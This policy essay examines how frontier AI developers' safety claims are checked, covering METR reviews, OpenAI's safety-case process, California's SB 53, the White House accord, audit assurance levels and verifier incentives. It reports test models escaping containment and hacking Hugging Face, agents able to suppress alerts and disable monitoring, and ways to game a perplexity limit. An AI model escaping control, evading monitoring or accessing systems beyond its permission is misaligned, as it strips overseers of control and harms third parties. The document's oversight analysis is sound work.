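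METR published that review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it concerned. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 in between, and it released 5.2 four days after the review came out. If METR had found a serious danger, the revocation lag would already have been almost four months before anyone decided what to do.

Outsiders did some work before release, but with less information. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and ten business days of access to the model. METR's September 2026 evaluation relied mainly on the information from Anthropic, supplemented by a few tests of its own. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before release, and found the model a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic could edit the summaries of both evaluations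 before METR signed off on them. The timing is improving. METR's high-access study of research at Anthropic, which came out just before the release of Mythos 5.2, also covered an early version of that model.

Anthropic has also revised a conclusion against its own interest. In its September system card, it raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in hacking tests had made it less certain. The Nimrod safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe and included no such correction.

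### Who accepts the argument

People use "safety case" both for a document that a regulator must accept and for one that its own author approves, and the two can look identical.

| Case | Who writes it | Who decides whether it is good enough | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK offshore platform | the operator | HSE, with a government minister for oil and gas | before operation |
| Nimrod | BAE Systems and a ministry team | the ministry, which also ran the aircraft | after about 30 years of flying |
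| Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic | Anthropic, with comments from outsiders | often after release |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | the training team | OpenAI's senior leaders | before training starts or continues |

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, is the most developed attempt at self-approval. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run continues with reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration, because it doubts that anyone can yet make one for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

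The Chinese journalist 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After the training team writes its case, someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. Auditors must have enough access to check the case.

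The dissent addresses the Nimrod problem well, because it gives one person the job of doubting the case. The individual vetoes also help, since a single doubter does not have to persuade the rest. But every person with a veto works for a company that loses money when training stops, and no outsider can enforce the guidelines. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a case that OpenAI approves is still a declaration by the maker, however careful the internal review. Anthropic's reports are also declarations by the maker, even when METR reviews them, because METR cannot refuse permission.

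A regulator with the power to refuse a safety case could require the developer to submit the internal dissent and the training team's reply along with it. The regulator could then start from the objections of someone who knows the system well. The dissenter would also need protection, because they might otherwise soften their objections.

### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed applying a similar idea across the industry, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared because a cautious company otherwise falls behind. It says that it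 halted work on its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment, and that the halt hurt it against competitors.

The proposal would measure ability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th piece of a text that is N pieces long,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum for developers' models. Researchers also use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

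Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that limiting loss has serious drawbacks. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes the finished model capable. Developers could game the measure. A limit would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same loss but different capability scores, 127 and 149.

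*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an easy but crude way to game such a limit. A developer could train a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give every Z in the test text a probability of zero, which would make its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one, such as training the model on data chosen to raise its perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still support a perplexity limit, preferably alongside other limits, if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They also think perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it is at least a number.

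Perplexity would determine when a developer owes a safety case, but somebody would still have to judge whether the case was good enough. The measure that triggers the requirement can be fairly rough, provided that it does not miss jumps as large as the one from GPT-4o to o3. A second trigger based on the finished model's test scores would catch those. The lack of a judge is the harder problem. Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until they name a judge, each developer would decide for itself whether its safeguards were adequate, just when it had the most to gain from a favourable answer.

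## Frontier AI developers' safety statements under state laws and the White House accord

California law also lets each developer judge its own safeguards, but the developer must publish how it does so and must not mislead the public about the risks. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. Exactly a year later, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in which they promised outside audits, which SB 53 does not require. Neither the law nor the accord requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

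### What SB 53 requires

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

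| Duty | Who has it | Who receives the information | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | large developers | the public | review every year; publish major changes within 30 days |
| Basic report on a new model | all frontier developers | the public | by the day of release |
| Summary of the model's catastrophic risks | large developers | the public | by the day of release |
| Summary of risks from models used inside the company | large developers | the state, in confidence | every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
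| Report of a critical safety incident | all frontier developers | the state, in confidence | within 15 days of discovery |

The state's Office of Emergency Services receives these reports. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

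In the framework, the developer must explain, among other things, how it decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. A developer that wrote "we rarely use outside assessors" would therefore seem to comply.

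Under California's SB 53, a large developer violates the law if it breaks its own published framework. This is probably the most useful part of SB 53, because it turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. If one of the companies that signed the White House accord wrote the promised audit into its framework, California could enforce that commitment. But every precise commitment gives the state something to sue over, so a cautious lawyer will advise a vague one. A developer that is about to break a commitment can also change it, and has 30 days to publish the change and the reasons for it.

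The public reports are due only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders. If only its own staff use the model, the developer need not tell the public anything about it, and the state gets a summary of the risks. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must say what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

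### Which incidents count

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (tests designed to provoke such deception don't count)

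Under the first of these, a developer would not have to report the theft of even the world's most capable model's weights until somebody got hurt. By then the state would have lost its best chance to act, since nobody can recall a stolen copy.

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), none of these incidents triggered SB 53, and OpenAI itself disclosed the hack. A hack that injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage can probably count only under the fourth heading of the definition. The developer is the first to judge whether it does, so a decision not to report is an unchecked claim that the hack doesn't qualify.

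The 15 days also start only when the developer discovers the incident, which gives a company with poor monitoring longer to report.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to watch for model behavior that could get past a third party's security controls and expose that party's confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not an agent that attacked only its developer's own computers, though OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that get around internal controls. California should make developers report both kinds of incident, because an agent that can switch off its developer's monitoring seems at least as worrying as one that breaks into another company.

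### Employees as challengers

Outsiders can rarely see the records behind a safety claim, so SB 53 depends heavily on employees to report problems. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to journalists or independent evaluators.

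Large developers must also run an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously. A person who reports a concern gets a monthly update. The company's directors see the reports every quarter, but a director accused in a report does not see that report.

Covered employees have strong protection. Once an employee shows that whistleblowing probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This puts the burden on the company whose claims are in dispute, whereas in patent cases the challenger must meet that standard.

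However, SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. "Illusion" goes a little far, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53. The main gap is that an engineer outside the safety team has much less protection when reporting a danger that breaks no rule, and SB 53 leaves many such dangers because it sets few fixed standards.

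SB 53 also offers whistleblowers no reward. The MORSECORP insider received $851,000, while an AI safety researcher who reports a false statement to California can at most keep the job, or recover legal fees after winning a lawsuit.

### What a false statement costs

A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not misstate how well it follows its framework. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

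Because a statement must meet both conditions, a developer that sincerely trusted careless tests could still be liable. This gives the developer a reason to check its tests before publishing the results, which partly addresses the problem of honest mistakes.

SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but owes no penalty under it.

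For a company just above the $500 million threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 17.5 hours of revenue. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that much in under an hour.

The cap used to be higher. An analysis from the California Legislature lists this and other late changes to the bill:

| Provision | Before the changes | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
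| Contractors who report dangers | protected | not protected |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | public | confidential summary to the state |
| False or misleading statements | banned | banned unless made in good faith and reasonable |
| Certain kinds of incident | reportable without actual harm | reportable only if harm results |

In the first section's example, a false safety statement is worth $2 million to the developer, so the lower cap of $1 million would not deter the developer even if detection were certain. The attorney general might find several violations in one false report, which would raise the total penalty, but the law has no rule for counting them.

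### "Trust but verify"

The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced that the bill would build on the group's "trust, but verify" approach (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The fullest defence of that approach is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, with Scott Singer as lead writer.

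The report starts from an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. Because developers hold much of the expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind those safeguards. Government bodies then check the developers' claims.

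California's approach is a sensible response to Shavell's point about regulators who lack information, because the state first tries to learn what the developer knows. The approach also treats waiting for better information as valuable, which the first section's formula did not include.

SB 53 lets the state accept developers' safety statements but gives it limited means to check them. The state receives confidential risk summaries, incident reports and tips from employees, and anyone can compare a developer's published framework with its conduct. But the law does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to inspect a developer's computers, demand its test records or run its own tests. The office must review incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Because this system relies on outsiders to challenge developers' claims, the office should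 at least be required to review the public's reports.

An outside audit would fill part of this gap. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, earlier proposals would have required audits and a "kill switch", but the final law left them out. A large developer must say in its report on a new model how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can lawfully answer that they weren't involved at all. HSE, by contrast, can refuse a weak safety case and keep an oil platform from operating.

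Ziosi and coauthors acknowledge much of this. They say California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They also want it to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. California must still decide how detailed the frameworks should be and which incident reports officials should look at first.

Since working on the report, one of its 13 authors has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. The authors' criticisms apply to both the state and the companies. Still, a state that wants independent checkers will be hiring from the same small group of experts as the companies it checks.

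The first official evidence should come from the Office of Emergency Services, which from 1 January 2027 must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming developers. Because so few kinds of incident count, the first report could be almost empty even if much went wrong.

New York and Illinois have followed California with laws of their own. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

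### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53.

The case is nevertheless about a developer's unverified safety statements. OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, which Bonta alleges was misleading. The complaint describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped.

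OpenAI replied that California's suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company says it has since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

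If the allegations are true, the victim noticed that the safety statement was false, and neither the developer nor the state did. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might apply, but OpenAI could answer that it honestly and reasonably believed its monitoring worked, and it would risk at most $1 million per violation. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from risky ones, including profits earned before anyone objected.

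The complaint also shows how hard it is to verify a claim afterwards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. In a statement to the press, OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. Even so, an official with subpoena powers was still arguing about access four months after the attack, and a researcher without those powers would have even less chance of seeing the records.

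Boone reports that the suit also alleges OpenAI found agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This allegation comes much closer to SB 53's fourth kind of incident. The law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so the public would not normally learn whether the company had filed one.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (listed in September as its AI company, xAI) signed the accord of 29 September 2026, officially the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon are not signatories. Unlike SB 53, which applies to any company that meets its thresholds, the accord covers only companies that chose to sign.

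The accord's four commitments had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to Stan, each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

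These promises go further than SB 53 in one respect, since the California law doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. But the deadline is for hiring one, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, release several new models during 2027 and still be waiting for its first audit. None of the five dated steps requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings or to hold back a model if they are bad.

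Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is also no penalty for missing a deadline. The standards due in January are internal, so a company could set a low one and meet it.

The phrase "external auditor" is also vague. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune column, Desai (2026) sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance services and would gain from stricter rules about who may do this work. The question is still a good one, because the Pentagon had trouble vetting its own assessment firms even with a formal procedure.

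The accord and SB 53 could reinforce each other. If a large developer falsely announced that it had hired an independent auditor, the announcement would probably be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and California could sue. If the developer admitted that it had missed the deadline, California could act only if the developer had included the audit in its own framework.

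### Is a light regime enough?

Supporters of a light regime mostly point to how fast AI changes. AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In SB 53's findings, lawmakers add that rules should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Both concerns are reasonable. If California had fixed a list of required tests in 2025, many would now be too easy, as METR's hardest ready-made tasks were for Claude Mythos 5.

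Critics say California gave up too much. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the state weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry and traded away provisions on safety and liability. Wiener had also written SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and accepted a narrower law to get one passed. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener called it a mistake that the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

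The risk of locking in bad rules is a good argument against prescribing particular tests or safeguards while experts still disagree about them, but a weak one against most of what the late amendments removed. Officials don't need to know the best way to secure a model to protect a contractor who reports a danger, hear about an escape that hurt nobody, inspect test records, or impose a fine large enough to matter to a large company. Each of these measures would produce more of the evidence that the Carnegie report calls for, and none would tie developers to a method that might soon be out of date.

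California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November his office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). If California sets those standards before it can check compliance, it will get more unverified declarations from developers, on more subjects.

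## Independent verifiers for AI developers and who pays them

Six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors, but the promise doesn't specify how much those auditors may see. A reviewer who gets three weeks with a chatbot and one who spends months in the company's records can both call their work an audit. An independent verifier is an organisation, other than the developer and the government, that checks a developer's claims. It is useful only if it can see the relevant records and safely report bad news.

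### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine a whole company instead of a single model. A clean result for the main product can mislead if the company runs a riskier model internally, relaxes a filter after the test, or secures its public website but leaves the model's weights exposed to theft. Auditors would therefore look at the company's models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

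The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor sees and how much it must take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Example of what an oversight body could conclude | What could still be wrong | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | a few weeks; test access to versions of one system; some internal information | tests found no sign that this system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | abilities that only skilled testers can draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
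| AAL-2, moderate | months; internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | the company's test results are real, and it followed its own release rules | problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | several years; full access to every model; authority to examine anything | the company has run no large training run in secret | tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | several million dollars a year |
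| AAL-4, very high | continuous checks; tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections; several separate teams | the company is keeping to an agreed limit on computing power, even if it is trying to cheat | new methods of evasion; compromised chips | several million dollars a year |

An oversight body that relies on an AAL-1 report is still mostly taking the developer's word, because the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. METR's ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 seem to be roughly at this level. AAL-2 audits are much better at exposing carelessness, such as a company publishing only its favourable test results, but the auditors still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them.

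Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027. Some of the most important claims, such as a promise to stay below a shared capability limit, can only be verified at AAL-3 or AAL-4. For now, an oversight body has to treat such promises as largely unverified, no matter who does the audit.

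The formula from the first section gives a rough idea of when a deeper audit is worth its price. In the invented example with a possible billion-dollar loss, 5% of claims were false and each false claim cost $64.2 million on average, or $3.21 million per claim received. Moving from a $450,000 audit to a $1 million one costs another $550,000, which is worth paying if the deeper audit catches at least 17 more of every hundred false claims, since 17% of $3.21 million is about $550,000. AAL-2 very plausibly would catch that many more if the false claims come from honest mistakes and sloppy testing, but it may not if they are deliberate lies.

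Good access doesn't guarantee good tests, however. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. An auditor with years of full access could still miss a dangerous ability if its tests measure the wrong things.

Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues want each report to list the assumptions behind its conclusions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. This would help with fast release schedules, because an auditor who has spent months learning how a company decides what to release doesn't have to start again with each model.

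### What the new laws and bills would require

Neither the main federal bill nor the two state schemes would make a developer wait for a verifier's approval before releasing a model.

| Scheme | Status | Must developers hire a verifier? | What happens if a model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | introduced in July 2026 | yes, the largest ones | the verifier recommends fixes; the government can suspend the model if catastrophe is imminent |
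| SB 813 (California) | signed on 9 September 2026 | no | no direct consequence; a court may consider the audit |
| Connecticut pilot | enacted in spring 2026 | apparently not | the developer lacks a certificate that would help it in court |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards make the expected benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risk. This is a sensible question, but two honest verifiers could easily answer it differently. Developers somewhat below that size would need only a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety frameworks.

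The verifier must report at least every six months, and it sends the report to the government and the developer at the same time. Anthropic, by contrast, could edit METR's summaries before METR signed off on them. After receiving the report, the developer has 14 days to say what it will do about any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. If the verifier learns between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to tell the government and the developer.

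This is presume-then-revoke with a permanent, paid challenger. It could work quickly in an emergency, because a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and each day of noncompliance can cost the developer $10 million. Most of the delay before revocation would therefore come from detection, which could take up to six months if the verifier noticed the problem only while preparing its next report.

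The bill is much weaker when a risk is unacceptable but not imminent. It then gives the Secretary no power to suspend the model. A developer can owe up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire a verifier, give it access or answer its report, but the bill leaves it to later regulations to determine when the developer must make the recommended repairs. Congress could close this gap by letting the Secretary restrict a model whose developer has left a serious, documented problem unfixed for, say, 60 days.

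The bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over transparency, auditing or incident reporting. Courts would have to decide how much of SB 53 stays in force.

An early draft of California's SB 813 took a different approach, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a state-approved private body had certified the model that caused an injury, a court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. As with patents, a light check could have given the developer's claim more legal weight than the check justified.

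Lawmakers dropped that presumption before Governor Newsom signed the bill. In the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The law doesn't require developers to have an audit. The state has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approving verifiers, so developers may have no approved verifier before then. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law after that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because California would be setting its own rules while national and international standards were still developing.

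A voluntary audit is weaker evidence for an oversight body than it seems, because companies that expect to do well are more likely to commission one and SB 813 does not require developers to publish bad results.

Connecticut kept part of the bargain that California gave up. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers in a multi-year pilot, and that their certificates will help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability. The pilot could produce useful evidence if the state tracks how often certified systems later cause harm, compared with similar uncertified ones.

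On 29 September 2026, Mark Warner tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act in the US Senate by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection defeats. Ted Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it* (Belmore, 2026). Republican senators stopped two AI safety bills that month, including this one, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Senate never voted, so the bill's failure is weak evidence of how many senators support such a law. Separate talks between the parties had also stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

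### Who hires the verifier

AI Frontiers' essay, which the Institute for Law & AI also published, objects that under most of these plans the developer would choose and pay its own verifier. A verifier that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. California lets verifiers take payment from the companies they assess, provided that the fee does not depend on the result. This rule bars a company from paying more for a favorable result, but the company can still switch to a more lenient verifier the next year.

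The number of clients matters a great deal here. Suppose a verifier has n equally valuable clients, and an unfavourable report always loses it the client concerned. If it writes a false favourable report instead, it keeps everyone unless it is caught, in which case it loses its licence and all n clients. With a probability q of being caught, honesty pays only if

q > 1/n

If a verifier has five clients, a 20% chance of being caught is enough to keep it honest. With two clients, the chance must exceed 50%. With only one, even certain discovery isn't enough, because the verifier would lose just as much by reporting honestly. Few developers are large enough to need a licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act, so each verifier could easily end up with only one or two clients. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have several sources of income, and at AAL-3 they would forbid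 auditors to depend on a single client.

Real verifiers also care about their reputations, and many of their staff took the job because they worry about AI, so the outlook is less bleak than the formula implies. But an oversight body can't easily tell a principled verifier from a pliable one before something goes wrong.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short of the standard, unless it had already reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives verifiers a good reason to document the problems they find. The bill also protects them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. An injured person could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, since a small non-profit could never pay a billion-dollar claim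 and might otherwise refuse the work. But with this much protection, a careless verifier risks little except the loss of its licence.

The AI Frontiers essay would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that overlooks a danger has to pay for the resulting harm, which gives it a financial reason to assess the developer carefully. This is an improvement for losses that an insurer can cover. It helps much less with a catastrophe, because the insurer pays only up to the policy limit and has few past AI disasters on which to base a price. Mandatory insurance would probably work best for ordinary harm, alongside verifiers paid by someone other than the developer.

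### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay verifiers comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there hired and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution for the state regulator. In the trial, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for some plants but not others.

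The organisers randomly assigned auditors to the plants in the new scheme and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians then repeated the measurements at some of the plants, so an auditor who invented a reading risked being caught.

Auditors under the old arrangement tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, even when the true figure was above it. Auditors in the new scheme reported far more truthfully, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less. The fall in pollution matters more than the better reports, which are of little use to people living near a factory unless the factory changes its behaviour. Many factories apparently did so once they could no longer count on a clean report.

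The trial introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. In the formula above, central payment with random assignment removes the cost of honesty, because a displeased client can no longer take its business elsewhere, and re-checks raise q. An oversight body that could afford only one of the changes would have to guess which to choose.

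Pollution is also easier to re-measure than AI safety. Two technicians with the same instrument should get similar readings from the same chimney, while two verifiers can reasonably disagree about whether a model has hidden aims. The method would transfer best to narrow claims, such as a score on a fixed set of hacking tasks, which a second verifier can rerun on the same version of the model.

The FRONTIER Act contains part of the Gujarat scheme. The Commerce Department could order another assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, and if it did so at random, every verifier would know that its work might be checked. The bill lacks central payment, but it lets the department charge large developers a registration fee, so Congress could add an audit fee and have the department choose and pay the verifiers. The government would then need to resist political pressure over which verifier audits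 which company, and assigning verifiers at random would help.

### Boeing and checks by the maker's own staff

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a June 2026 essay that frontier models should face testing and audits like those for aircraft, and that a regulator should be able to block or reverse their release. *SB 813* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the essay and Anthropic's proposal that evaluators should have no financial interest in the developer. This would require verification first and be stricter than the FRONTIER Act.

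Aviation also shows how such a system can weaken when the company being checked employs the checkers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner's design before airlines can fly it. It has long let the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf, because they know the aircraft best and the agency has never had enough engineers to do everything itself. The FAA used this arrangement for the Boeing 737 MAX, which had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing everyone on board, and regulators around the world then grounded the rest. Boeing later admitted that employees had misled the FAA about the software.

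The FAA's approval of the part that failed rested heavily on the maker's own account, much as European type approval did for Volkswagen's emissions, even though the FAA had officially verified the aircraft first. Delegation isn't always a mistake, since the FAA used it for decades while flying became very safe. It is most dangerous where the maker has a strong commercial reason to play down a problem, and regulators should do those checks themselves. An AI regulator with the powers Amodei describes would need enough technical staff to repeat a developer's most important tests, or it would soon rely on the developer's employees to do them.

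### Whether employees can speak to the verifier

Documents contain what a company chose to write down, so a verifier has to talk to the people who were there to learn what happens when a test result threatens a release date. Staff interviews are central to AAL-2, and the FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to a developer's personnel. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. If that is right, a verifier who read only the finished safety documents might never have learned of those warnings.

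Employees will be candid only if they believe it is safe. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to the Associated Press, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. One reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out.

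Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A developer must protect some secrets, including some that would help an attacker, and an employee could break a legitimate rule while talking to a legitimate evaluator. But the effect on colleagues may be much the same whoever is right. An engineer who doesn't know which conversations with METR are allowed will probably tell METR less, and METR's reports will get worse even if nobody lies.

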